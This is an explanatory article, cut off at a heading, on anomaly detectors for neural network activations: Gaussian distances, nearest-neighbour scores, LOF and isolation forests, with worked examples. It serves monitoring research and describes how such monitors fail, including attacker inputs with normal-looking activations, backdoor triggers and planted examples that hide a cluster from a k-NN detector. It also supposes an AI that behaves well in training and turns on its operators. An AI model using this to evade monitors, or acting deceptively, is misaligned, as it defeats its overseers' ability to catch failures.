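# Nearest-neighbour distances and isolation forests as detectors of unusual neural activations

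## What is an activation anomaly detector, and what does the Gaussian version assume?

An activation anomaly detector flags an input when a neural network's activations, the numbers computed inside it, differ too much from those it produced on inputs its operators trust. Operators can then hold back the output or send it to a human reviewer. The detector needs examples of trusted inputs but no description of what might go wrong. A common version summarises the activations from those examples with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Nearest-neighbour distances and isolation forests also detect unusual activations, but without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

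Each layer of a neural network does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input is called an activation, or hidden state. For image classifiers, researchers mostly use activations from the layer just before the final class scores. In the SwinV2-B model examined in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), that vector has 1,024 coordinates. A language model produces a separate vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) mostly uses vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

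To build a detector, one runs the network on trusted inputs and stores the activations as a reference set, which papers also call a bank, a memory or a trusted set. Johnston and colleagues, for example, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of a group of "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. Their reference set held only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test questions were harder and used new names of both kinds. The detector had to pick out the Bob-like cases with no examples of them to learn from.

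A scoring rule then gives each new activation an anomaly score, which is higher the less the activation resembles the reference set. The detector flags activations that score above a threshold. Müller and Hein follow the usual practice in evaluations and set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. The false-alarm rate is then one in twenty, but only while later normal inputs resemble those used to set the threshold.

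### Why do without examples of the failure?

An alternative to anomaly detection is to train a classifier on activations from good and bad behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, lists both approaches: monitoring in which a simple linear classifier is used to detect malicious intent in a layer, and anomaly-based monitoring, in which normal activations form the baseline. The classifier needs labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which don't exist for a failure that has never happened or that nobody has thought of.

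Paul Christiano (2022) gave this concern a general form in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a model that predicts what a set of cameras in a vault will show. Normally a diamond appears on camera because the diamond is in the vault. A thief could swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the predicted picture would be the same. Christiano proposed to collect cases that are free of tampering, find the explanation for the model's predictions in those cases, and check whether that explanation also accounts for its prediction on each new input. If it does not, the input is a mechanistic anomaly, meaning that the model gives its usual output for an unusual reason. He acknowledged that he did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, notes that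 there is no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. He says the idea should cover both measurement tampering, as in the vault, and an AI that behaves well during training for strategic reasons and turns on its operators once it can succeed.

This goal differs from detecting unusual inputs, because a network may process a strange input in its ordinary way, or an ordinary-looking input in a strange way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the second case with an image classifier that contains a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker planted during training. The classifier may give two pictures the same label, "airplane", one because it has the features of an airplane and the other because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that the attacker chose as a trigger.

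An activation depends on both the input and how the network processes it, so a high anomaly score does not reveal which of the two was unusual. Much of the evidence on these detectors comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the data the model or detector was fitted to, and success on them may not carry over to backdoors or deception. Keenan and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft inputs that produce normal-looking activations while the model misbehaves. A detector can also flag harmless novelty. In Christiano's post, a model whose reference cases contain no robberies might defend the diamond in a clever new way, and a detector might flag that defence just as it would a theft.

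### Two measures of success

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of normal inputs and known anomalies, all kept out of the reference set, and often report two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95%, is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs through, so lower is better. The name follows a convention, also used in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), of calling normal inputs "positive", so an anomaly that passes as normal is a false positive.

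Suppose twenty normal inputs have the scores 1 to 20, and four anomalies score 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. There are 80 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input. The anomalies have the higher score in 10, 18, 20 and 20 of their pairs, 68 in all, so AUROC is 68/80 = 0.85. For FPR95, the threshold must accept nineteen of the twenty normal inputs, so it is 19. The anomalies at 10.5 and 18.5 are also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%. If the anomaly at 18.5 scored 19.5 instead, it would outscore only one more normal input, so AUROC would rise only to 0.86, but FPR95 would halve to 25%.

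Real detectors show the same gap. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and used photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The plain Gaussian score reached an AUROC of 0.939, but about 45% of the house numbers still passed at the 95% threshold. Their full method, which adjusts the input slightly and combines scores from several layers, raised AUROC to 0.991 and let fewer than 4% pass. However, they tuned that version on 1,000 images from the anomalous source. When they tuned it on artificially perturbed images instead, AUROC fell to 0.955 and about 24% of the house numbers passed. A good part of the improvement therefore came from examples of the anomalies, which a monitor for unknown failures would not have.

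### The Gaussian detector

The Gaussian score is the Mahalanobis distance: the distance from a mean, measured in units of the data's own spread in each direction. In its pooled form the detector computes one mean vector $\mu$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the whole reference set. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how far pairs of coordinates vary together. A new activation $z$ gets the score

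$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

With a single coordinate, this is $|z-\mu|/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks deviations along directions in which the reference set varies a lot and magnifies those along directions in which it hardly varies. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 counts as 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. Johnston and colleagues used the pooled form on their language models, with a separate mean and covariance for each layer.

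A classifier's training data come with class labels, and the class-wise form exploits them. Lee and colleagues introduced it for deep networks in 2018. It gives each class $c$ its own mean $\mu_c$, computed from the $N_c$ reference activations of that class, but lets all classes share one covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad D_{\text{class}}(z)=\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_w^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}.$$

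Here $N$ is the size of the reference set and $y_i$ is the class of the $i$-th activation. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses, the shared matrix $\Sigma_w$ is not the covariance of the whole dataset, because it measures each activation's deviation from its own class mean and leaves out the distances between classes. (Many papers omit the square root or put a minus sign in front, so that high means normal. Neither changes which inputs look most anomalous.)

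Müller and Hein spell out what the class-wise score takes for granted:

- The activations of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.
- The covariance matrix is the same for every class.

The formula works on any data with an invertible covariance matrix. The Gaussian assumption justifies treating a large distance as a sign of rarity. Under a Gaussian, the logarithm of the probability density equals a constant minus $D^2/2$, so a greater distance always means a less likely activation. It would be enough for the density to fall steadily as $D$ grows, but this condition fails if the reference activations have a hole in the middle.

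Sharing one covariance across classes can make the detector rank the less surprising of two activations as more anomalous. For example, if two classes of equal size lie on a line and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, their shared standard deviation is about 0.71. An activation 0.7 from the mean of the tight class is seven of that class's standard deviations out, but its score is about 1. An activation 2 from the mean of the wide class is only two of that class's standard deviations out, but its score is 2.8.

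Lee and colleagues' reason for expecting Gaussian classes comes from how classifiers compute probabilities. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the log-density of class $c$ contains the term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is the same for every class and cancels when one compares classes. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and a constant for each class. A softmax classifier, the standard final layer of an image classifier, has the same form, so they suggested that the activations feeding such a layer "might also" be Gaussian.

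Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax form, but so do many other distributions, so the softmax form doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian. Any factor common to all classes cancels, and that factor determines how activations spread out far from the means. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance classified about as accurately as the original softmax layer. This shows that the class means are in sensible places, but it doesn't test the shape of the distribution far from the means, where a detector has to identify unusual activations. Müller and Hein later found clear departures from the Gaussian shape in several image models.

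### Ten points on a line

To see the problem, suppose each activation is a single number and the reference set has ten of them: −3.2, −3.1, −3.0, −2.9 and −2.8 on the left, and 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 on the right. The two groups could come from two kinds of ordinary input that a network represents differently. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3.0.

Suppose two new activations lie at 0 and 6, neither of them near any reference point. The pooled detector gives the activation at 6 a distance of about 2 and the one at 0 a distance of exactly 0, the lowest possible score. It therefore ranks the activation at 0, in the middle of the gap, as more normal than all ten trusted activations, whose scores range from 0.93 to 1.07. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag 0 would also flag the whole reference set.

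Class labels can fix this. If the left five points have one label and the right five have another, the class means are −3 and 3, and the shared standard deviation drops to about 0.14.

| New activation | Pooled distance | Class-wise distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21.2 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

The class-wise detector easily flags both outsiders. So the pooled Gaussian fails here because it treats two clusters as one, and a person who knows about the clusters can correct for them. But with a language model that answers open-ended questions, there is often no list of classes, and labels do not help if one class splits into separate clusters. A mixture of several Gaussians could find clusters without labels, but someone has to choose how many. Müller and Hein also report that attempts to fit such mixtures to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection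 of over a million labelled photographs, had not succeeded without changes to the training.

A nonparametric detector does not assume that the data follow a distribution of a fixed form. The Gaussian detector reduces the ten points to a mean and a standard deviation, which do not preserve the gap in the middle. A nonparametric detector uses the stored points, or a structure built on them such as a set of trees, so it can detect that no trusted point lies near 0. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that a Gaussian summary, by contrast, removes the need to keep all the training activations. A nonparametric detector also still relies on assumptions, because someone has to decide what counts as near, and changing the scale of one coordinate can change the answer.

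## How does a nearest-neighbour distance score an activation?

A nearest-neighbour detector stores every activation in the reference set and scores a new one by its distance from the nearest stored ones. In the ten-point example, the stored activations closest to 0 are at −2.8 and 2.8, and the one closest to 6 is at 3.2, so 0 and 6 both score 2.8. A new activation at 3.05, inside the right-hand group, is 0.05 from its nearest neighbours. Any threshold between 0.05 and 2.8 separates 0 and 6 from this ordinary activation, without labels or prior knowledge that the data fall into two groups.

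The distance to the closest neighbour depends heavily on chance, because one stray activation in the reference set can make any activation near it look normal. Detectors therefore often use the k-NN distance, the distance to the k-th nearest activation in that set.

### The algorithm

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the k-NN distance to image classifiers. Their algorithm has four steps:

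1. Run the trained network on its training images and store the activation from the layer before the class scores, after dividing each vector by its own length (L2 normalization).
2. Compute the activation $z^*$ of the new image in the same way, and measure its ordinary straight-line distance to each stored activation.
3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest, $r_k(z^*)=\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert$, as the anomaly score.
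4. Flag the image if the score exceeds the threshold, which again typically lets 95% of normal images pass.

The threshold should come from normal images outside the reference set. A stored activation is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so scores computed on the reference set would be too low unless one skips that match. The scoring uses no class labels or covariance matrix, although the network learned from labels.

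Database researchers were ranking outliers by their distance to the k-th neighbour by 2000, before the idea was applied to neural networks. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo worked out some of its statistical properties in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019). In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel checked whether the training examples nearest to an input at each hidden layer belonged to the class that the network predicted. Sun and colleagues used only the distance to the neighbours, not their class labels.

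### How Sun and colleagues tested it

They ran their main experiments on two image classifiers of different sizes.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Coordinates per activation | 512 | 2,048 |
| Images in the reference set | 50,000 | over a million |
| k | 50 | 1,000 |
| OOD images | house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN, iSUN, Places365), textures | plants (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN, Places365), textures |

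They trained each network in two ways. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct class a higher probability. Supervised contrastive training also uses the labels, but it pulls the activations of images from the same class together, so it acts directly on the distances that the detector measures. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training ran for 500 passes through the data and ordinary training for 100, so a difference between the two networks may come partly from longer training. This does not affect comparisons between two detectors on the same network.

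They also tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, a different convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and harder anomalies such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. All of these anomalies are images from other sources, so the experiments don't test whether the method can detect unusual processing of an ordinary-looking image.

### From distance to density

The k-NN distance is more than a convenient measure of remoteness, because it also estimates how densely the reference activations are packed around a point. Suppose the $n$ stored activations are independent draws from a probability density $p$. Around a new activation $z^*$, draw the smallest ball that contains $k$ of them. Its radius is $r_k$, and it holds a share $k/n$ of the reference set. If the density hardly changes inside the ball, the probability of landing there is about the density at the centre times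 the volume $V$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{k}{n}\approx p(z^*)\,V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat p(z^*)=\frac{k}{n\,V}=\frac{k}{n\,c_d\,r_k(z^*)^{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

On a line, the "ball" is an interval of length $2r_k$. With $k=5$ in the ten-point example, the fifth neighbour of an activation at 3.0 is 0.2 away, so the estimated density is 5/(10 × 0.4) = 1.25. At 0, the fifth neighbour is 3.0 away and the estimate falls to 5/(10 × 6) ≈ 0.08, which is also the approximate estimate at 6. Since $k$ and $n$ are the same for every activation, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. A detector that only has to rank activations can therefore use the distance instead of the density.

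The approximation pulls $k$ in two directions. A small $k$ keeps the ball small, so that the density is nearly constant inside it, but the count then depends on a few stored points. A large $k$ gives a steadier count over a ball that may cover quite different regions. Sun and colleagues cite a convergence result that contains both effects. For normalized activations with $m$ coordinates, it bounds the expected error by terms of the size of $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$. (The exponent has $m-1$ because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it.)

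With the CIFAR-10 values, the term for the ball is $(50/50{,}000)^{1/511}\approx 0.99$. Even with $k=1$, reducing it to one half would require $n$ to be about $10^{154}$. So if activations spread through all 511 dimensions, the result gives no useful assurance about the density estimate. A 1% increase in distance also lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160. The case for using the method on real networks therefore depends on activations occupying far fewer dimensions, or on the distances ranking inputs well even where the densities are wrong.

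### What the theorem establishes

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding the k-NN distance is equivalent to a Bayes classifier, which decides by the probability that an activation is normal given where it lies. They assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs at test time are anomalies. With estimated densities $\hat p_{in}$ for normal activations and $\hat p_{out}$ for anomalies, the classifier accepts $z$ when

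$$\hat P(\text{normal}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat p_{in}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat p_{in}(z)+\varepsilon\,\hat p_{out}(z)}\;\ge\;\beta .$$

Nobody knows the distribution of the anomalies, so they assume that it is flat: $\hat p_{out}$ equals a constant $\hat c_0$ wherever $\hat p_{in}$ is below a cutoff $t$, and zero everywhere else. They set

$$t=\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,\hat c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

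By Theorem 6.1, the k-NN detector and this classifier accept exactly the same activations when the distance threshold is chosen to match $t$. Where $\hat p_{in}$ is at least $t$, there are no anomalies by assumption, so the probability of being normal is 1 and the classifier accepts. Where $\hat p_{in}$ is below $t$, the classifier rejects, because acceptance would require $\hat p_{in}\ge t$. The classifier therefore only checks whether the estimated density reaches $t$, which is the same as checking whether $r_k$ is small enough.

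This result is weaker than "equivalent to the Bayes optimal estimator" suggests. The detector matches a rule built from estimated densities, so it can differ from the true optimum by as much as those estimates are wrong. Beyond those estimates, the result depends mostly on the assumption about anomalies. According to the paper's appendix, the cutoff is "chosen to satisfy the theorem".

Real anomalies may not be spread evenly through activation space. A backdoor trigger, for example, might give every triggered image nearly the same activation. If normal activations are moderately dense there, the best rule would flag that region before emptier ones where anomalies seldom occur. But a threshold on the k-NN distance always flags the emptier regions first.

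### How many neighbours?

The ten-point example shows what happens when $k$ is too large.

| New activation | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 8.8 |

Each group has only five members, so with $k=6$ the sixth neighbour of an ordinary activation at 3.0 lies across the gap. That activation then scores higher than the outsider at 0, which is the same mistake the pooled Gaussian makes. Normal activations in a well-separated group get low scores only if $k$ is no larger than the group.

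Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and picked one with a validation procedure from earlier work. The chosen $k$ was not a consistent share of class size. It was 50 for CIFAR-10, or 1% of the 5,000 training images in each class, and 200 for CIFAR-100, or 40% of a class. For ImageNet it was 1,000, about as many images as a class contains. Many ImageNet classes resemble one another, so a ball that extends beyond one class may still contain similar images. A $k$ that large would probably be risky if every class were isolated like the groups in the example.

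They found that the best $k$ shrinks in proportion to the reference set, from 1,000 with all of ImageNet to 10 with a random 1% of it. The density formula explains why, since the ball that holds a given share $k/n$ of the data has roughly the same radius in both cases.

Other applications use quite different numbers of neighbours. *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Bukhsh and Saeed, 2022) applied the same algorithm to sound classifiers, with $k=5$ for a model of spoken keywords and $k=100$ for a model of coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) looked for unfamiliar objects in driving scenes by comparing each patch of an image with 100,000 stored ones. The detector worked best with about three neighbours and got worse with more.

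The claim that the method needs no anomalies holds for setting the threshold, which requires only normal data. But choosing $k$ by how well the detector performs requires some anomalies, even if they are artificial, and the best $k$ for those may not be the best for an unforeseen failure.

### Anomalies inside the reference set

Suppose three anomalies, at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, are accidentally added to the ten trusted activations in the reference set. A new anomaly at 6.0 now scores 0 with $k=1$ and only 0.1 with $k=3$, below the scores of many ordinary activations. With $k=4$, the fourth neighbour is the trusted point at 3.2, and the score goes back up to 2.8. In general, $k$ has to exceed the size of any tight cluster of anomalies in the reference set. It also can't exceed the size of the normal groups, so only 4 and 5 work here.

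Gu and colleagues prove a general version for data in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the points are anomalies. The method is guaranteed to separate these from the normal points only if $k/n>\varepsilon$. Their counterexample puts all the anomalies at one point. If $k/n$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, each anomaly has $k$ neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score. This is the worst case, because anomalies that lie far apart don't lower one another's scores. They show that when $k/n>\varepsilon$ and the gap between anomalies and normal data is large enough, normal points deep inside a dense region all score lower than every anomaly, so only normal points near the edge of the distribution can be misclassified.

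With 50,000 stored activations and $k=50$, fifty contaminated examples, or 0.1% of the set, are enough to hide a cluster. If an attacker planted a backdoor by adding images with the trigger to the training data, and the operator uses that data as the reference set, the set already contains triggered activations. A larger $k$ helps only if it exceeds the number of planted examples.

Contamination also affects whether to use the distance to the k-th neighbour or the average distance to all $k$, a choice that otherwise seems minor. With $k=4$ in the contaminated example, the new anomaly at 6.0 has a k-th distance of 2.8 but an average distance of only 0.75, because three of its four neighbours are other anomalies. Gu and colleagues' analysis shows that averaging can shrink the gap between anomalies and normal points by the factor $(k/n-\varepsilon)/(k/n)$, while the k-th distance keeps the whole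 gap.

In practice, the k-th distance and the average distance usually perform alike. Sun and colleagues found that they did about equally well on ImageNet when each used its own best $k$. On 23 tabular datasets, Gu and colleagues report AUROCs within 0.05 of each other in 19 cases. The large exception is a set of handwritten digits, where the k-th distance reached 0.84 and the average only 0.54. Clustered anomalies would produce such a result, but the paper doesn't investigate the cause. Averaging is steadier, which is why Galesso and colleagues use it with their three neighbours. On a large collection of synthetic benchmarks, it also failed slightly less often than the k-th distance (56% against 58%).

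### Clusters of unequal density

A k-NN detector applies one distance threshold everywhere. This causes trouble when some kinds of normal input vary much more than others, as does using one covariance matrix for all classes. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues) gives the example of a loose cluster of 400 points and a tight one of 100, with a single outlier just outside the tight cluster. If that outlier is closer to its cluster than the points of the loose cluster are to one another, no distance threshold can flag it without also flagging many of the loose cluster's points.

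Their solution, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let $N_k(z)$ be the $k$ nearest stored activations of $z$, and let $r_k(o)$ be the distance from a stored activation $o$ to its own k-th neighbour. The calculation has three parts:

$$\text{reach}_k(z,o)=\max\{r_k(o),\ \lVert z-o\rVert\},$$

$$\text{lrd}_k(z)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(z)}\text{reach}_k(z,o)\right)^{-1},\qquad \text{LOF}_k(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(z)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(z)} .$$

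The reachability distance is the ordinary distance, except that it never drops below $r_k(o)$. This lower limit evens out random differences between points that are close together. The local reachability density (lrd) is one over the average of these distances. LOF is close to 1 for a point about as densely surrounded as its neighbours, and larger for a point more isolated than they are.

For example, take a tight cluster at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, and a loose one at 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 22, with $k=2$:

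| New activation | k-NN distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (outside the tight cluster) | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 15 (inside the loose cluster) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 26 (outside the loose cluster) | 6.0 | 1.7 |

The activation at 1.1 is five times as far from the tight cluster as that cluster's members are from one another, and LOF clearly marks it as unusual. By k-NN distance, it looks more normal than the activation at 15, which sits in the middle of ordinary data. But LOF scores the activation at 26 less than half as high as the one at 1.1, even though it is ten times as far from its second neighbour, because its neighbours are spread out too. Which ranking is better depends on whether a small departure from a uniform group is more worrying than a large one from a varied group, and we can't tell that from the geometry alone.

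LOF also needs a suitable number of neighbours, $k$. In a dataset with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points, Breunig and colleagues found that members of the smallest cluster stood out when $k$ was between 10 and 35. Members of the 35-point cluster stood out only from $k=45$, once their neighbourhoods included the smallest cluster and began to reach the largest. They recommend computing LOF for a range of $k$ values, starting at 10 or more, and keeping each point's highest score. The top of the range should be the size of the largest group that one would still want to call anomalous.

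The plain k-NN distance has done better than LOF on learned activations. On the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 for the k-NN distance and 0.935 for LOF, both with 50 neighbours. FPR95 was 11% for the k-NN distance and 40% for LOF. Bukhsh and Saeed found a similar gap on vocal sounds, with 0.924 for the k-NN distance and 0.852 for LOF, though they used 100 neighbours for the k-NN distance and 20 for LOF. Gu and colleagues got the opposite result on three of four tabular datasets with 500 or more columns, where LOF beat the average k-NN distance by 0.05 to 0.11. Those datasets contained raw measurements with the anomalies mixed in, so the image and sound studies are closer to scoring activations against a trusted reference set. Neither study tested LOF with a range of neighbour counts, which its inventors recommend.

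### Distances in high dimensions

As the number of dimensions grows, the distance from an activation to its nearest neighbour can approach the distance to the farthest point, a problem known as distance concentration. For example, if every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random points in two dimensions averages about 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are very close and others far apart. In 512 dimensions, the average is 32, but the standard deviation is still about 1. Among 50,000 such points, the nearest neighbour of a typical point is roughly 28 away and the farthest point roughly 36.

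A deviation in a few coordinates then has little effect on the distance. Suppose an anomaly is five standard deviations from the mean in one coordinate and ordinary in the other 511. This adds 25 to a squared distance of about 1,024, so the typical distance rises from 32.0 to 32.4. That increase is smaller than the differences of about 0.5 between normal activations in their typical distance to the reference set.

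How clearly near and far neighbours differ, however, depends on the number of directions in which the data actually vary, called the intrinsic dimension. Suppose the normal activations vary in only 10 of the 512 coordinates and are constant in the others. Distances between them now average about 4.4, again with a standard deviation of about 1, so near and far neighbours differ clearly. An anomaly that is off by 5 in one of the constant coordinates is at least 5 away from every stored activation, so the detector can easily find it. Gu and colleagues account for intrinsic dimension in their theory by requiring the probability within a distance $r$ of a normal point to grow at least as fast as a multiple of $r^b$. For data spread over a smooth surface, $b$ is the dimension of the surface and not the number of coordinates. A low intrinsic dimension would also improve the density estimate. With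 10 dimensions instead of 511, the error term of 0.99 for CIFAR-10 falls to about 0.5, which is still large but does shrink as the reference set grows.

Real activations lie somewhere between these extremes. Galesso and colleagues found that the k-NN distances in their driving scenes did not collapse to a single value, and that they separated familiar from unfamiliar objects better than scores based on the network's outputs. They also retrained a convolutional network and a transformer with activations of different sizes. Both networks had 384 coordinates by default. The convolutional network's detection improved greatly with fewer, but the transformer did best at 384, so the number of coordinates alone does not determine how much high dimension hurts detection. The researchers attribute part of the difference to transformers computing their activations in separate groups of coordinates,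 and imposing a similar grouping on the convolutional network improved its results.

High dimension also produces hubs, stored activations that are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. In two dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are the points around it, but in the 512-dimensional example nothing lies close, so points that are slightly closer to all the others in general can end up as the nearest. These tend to be points somewhat closer to the mean. One whose squared length is 448, where 512 is average, has a typical distance of 31 to other points instead of 32, which is a considerable difference when the distances vary by only about 1.

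Hubs can make anomalies look less remote, because the same few central activations may be the nearest neighbours of both normal and anomalous inputs. Normal activations far from the mean can cause false alarms, because they are far from all other activations. L2 normalization removes differences in length, but hubs can still form if the directions cluster around a mean. Hubs weaken when the intrinsic dimension is low, because neighbours are then close enough for local position to matter. An operator can check for hubs by counting how often each stored activation appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of a batch of normal inputs.

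## How does an isolation forest score an activation, and does it work on hidden states?

An isolation forest scores an activation by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the others. Suppose the ten-point line also contains an activation at 6. A cut at a random position between −3.2 and 6 has a 30% chance of landing between 3.2 and 6, and a cut there separates the activation at 6 from all the others. An activation at 3.05 has neighbours 0.05 away on either side, so separating it usually takes several cuts.

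Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. According to Liu's 2017 thesis, *Anomaly detection using isolation*, the method relies on anomalies being few and different from normal data, which makes them easy to isolate. The forest doesn't measure distances or fit a distribution, but distances still matter indirectly because a random cut is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one.

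### Growing the trees

With the usual settings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 256 activations at random from the reference set.
2. Pick one coordinate at random, and a cut value at random between the lowest and highest values of that coordinate in the sample.
3. Send the activations at or below the cut into one branch and the rest into another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch until it holds a single activation or lies eight cuts deep.
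5. Grow 100 trees in this way, each from a fresh sample.

To score a new activation $z$, one follows it down each tree and counts the cuts on its path, $h(z)$. The limit of eight is the depth at which a perfectly balanced tree would separate 256 activations ($2^8=256$). Paths longer than that belong to normal activations, which the detector has no need to tell apart. If a branch still holds $m$ activations when growth stops, the path gets an extra $c(m)$, an estimate of the cuts that would have followed. The anomaly score is

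$$s(z)=2^{-E[h(z)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $E[h(z)]$ is the average path length over the trees and $n$ is the sample size. The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length in a random tree with $n$ points, about 10.2 for $n=256$. An activation with an average path of 10.2 cuts therefore scores 0.5, and one with an average of 5 cuts scores 0.71. Dividing by $c(n)$ doesn't change the ranking, so one can just as well compare the path lengths. University of Bucharest lecture slides reproduce an illustration from the 2008 paper in which a point in the middle of the data takes 12 cuts to isolate and an outlier takes 4.

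The settings of 100 trees and 256 activations per tree are also the defaults in the Weka software's *IsolationForest*. A sample of 256 is small next to the 50,000 or more activations in a typical image reference set, but small samples protect against contamination. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, the 2012 journal version of the method, reports that they counter masking, in which clustered anomalies hide one another. Fifty planted images among 50,000 are enough to hide a backdoor from a k-NN detector with $k=50$, but a random sample of 256 contains none of them 77% of the time and at most one 97% of the time, so nearly every tree is built without a cluster of them.

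### Expected depth on a line

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average number of cuts needed to isolate a point in one-dimensional data. They track the interval that still contains the point, which begins as the whole range of the data. Each cut moves one end of the interval inward. The probability that a cut lands in a particular gap between neighbouring points is the width of that gap divided by the length of the current interval. The process is a random walk, since the next step depends only on the current interval, and it stops when the interval has shrunk to the point itself.

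For points $x_1<x_2<\dots<x_n$, let $g_j=x_{j+1}-x_j$ be the width of the gap just to the right of $x_j$. The expected depth of $x_i$ is

$$\bar h(x_i)=\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_j}{x_i-x_j}+\sum_{j>i}\frac{g_{j-1}}{x_j-x_i}.$$

Each term is the probability that one particular gap adds a cut to the path of $x_i$. For a gap between $x_j$ and $x_{j+1}$, to the left of $x_i$, the first cut to land between $x_j$ and $x_i$ is equally likely to land anywhere on that stretch. If it lands in the gap, the path grows by one; otherwise, the gap goes into a different branch from $x_i$ and can never add a cut to its path. The probability is therefore the width of the gap divided by the length of the stretch.

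If we add an activation at 0 to the ten trusted points, the two gaps next to it contribute 1 each and the eight narrow gaps inside the groups contribute about 0.03 each, so its expected depth is 2.26. If we add one at 6 instead, the gap next to it contributes 1, the wide gap between the groups contributes 5.6/8.8 = 0.636, and the eight narrow gaps contribute 0.176 in total, so its expected depth is 1.81. Both activations lie 2.8 from their nearest neighbour, but the forest ranks the one at 6 as more anomalous because its expected depth is lower. An ordinary activation at 3.05 has an expected depth of 4.76, so the forest separates both outsiders from normal data in this example.

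The gap between a point and its immediate neighbour always adds exactly 1 to the point's expected depth. A point with neighbours on both sides therefore has an expected depth of at least 2, however wide the empty region around it, while a point at the end of the line can have an expected depth as low as 1. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the forest is less sensitive to central anomalies than a k-NN detector is.

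A normal point can even score higher than any anomaly in the middle of the data, because the forest isolates it at a shallower depth. For example, if normal values have a long tail in which each gap is twice as wide as the one before, the last point in the tail has an expected depth of about $1+\tfrac13+\tfrac17+\tfrac1{15}+\dots\approx1.6$.

### Trees grown on trusted activations only

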